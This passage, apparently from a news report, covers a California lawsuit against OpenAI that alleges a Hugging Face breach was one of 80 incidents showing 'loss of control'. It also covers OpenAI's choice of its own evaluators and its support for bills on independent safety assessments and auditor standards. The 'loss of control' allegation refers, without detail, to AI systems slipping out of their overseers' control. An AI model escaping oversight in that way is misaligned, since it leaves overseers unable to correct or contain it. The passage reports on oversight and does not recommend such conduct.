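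California sued OpenAI the same week, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI chose its four evaluators, and its own executives still hold the veto over a training run. In September, OpenAI announced support for four Californian bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors. Common standards would make it harder for a company to find a lenient auditor.
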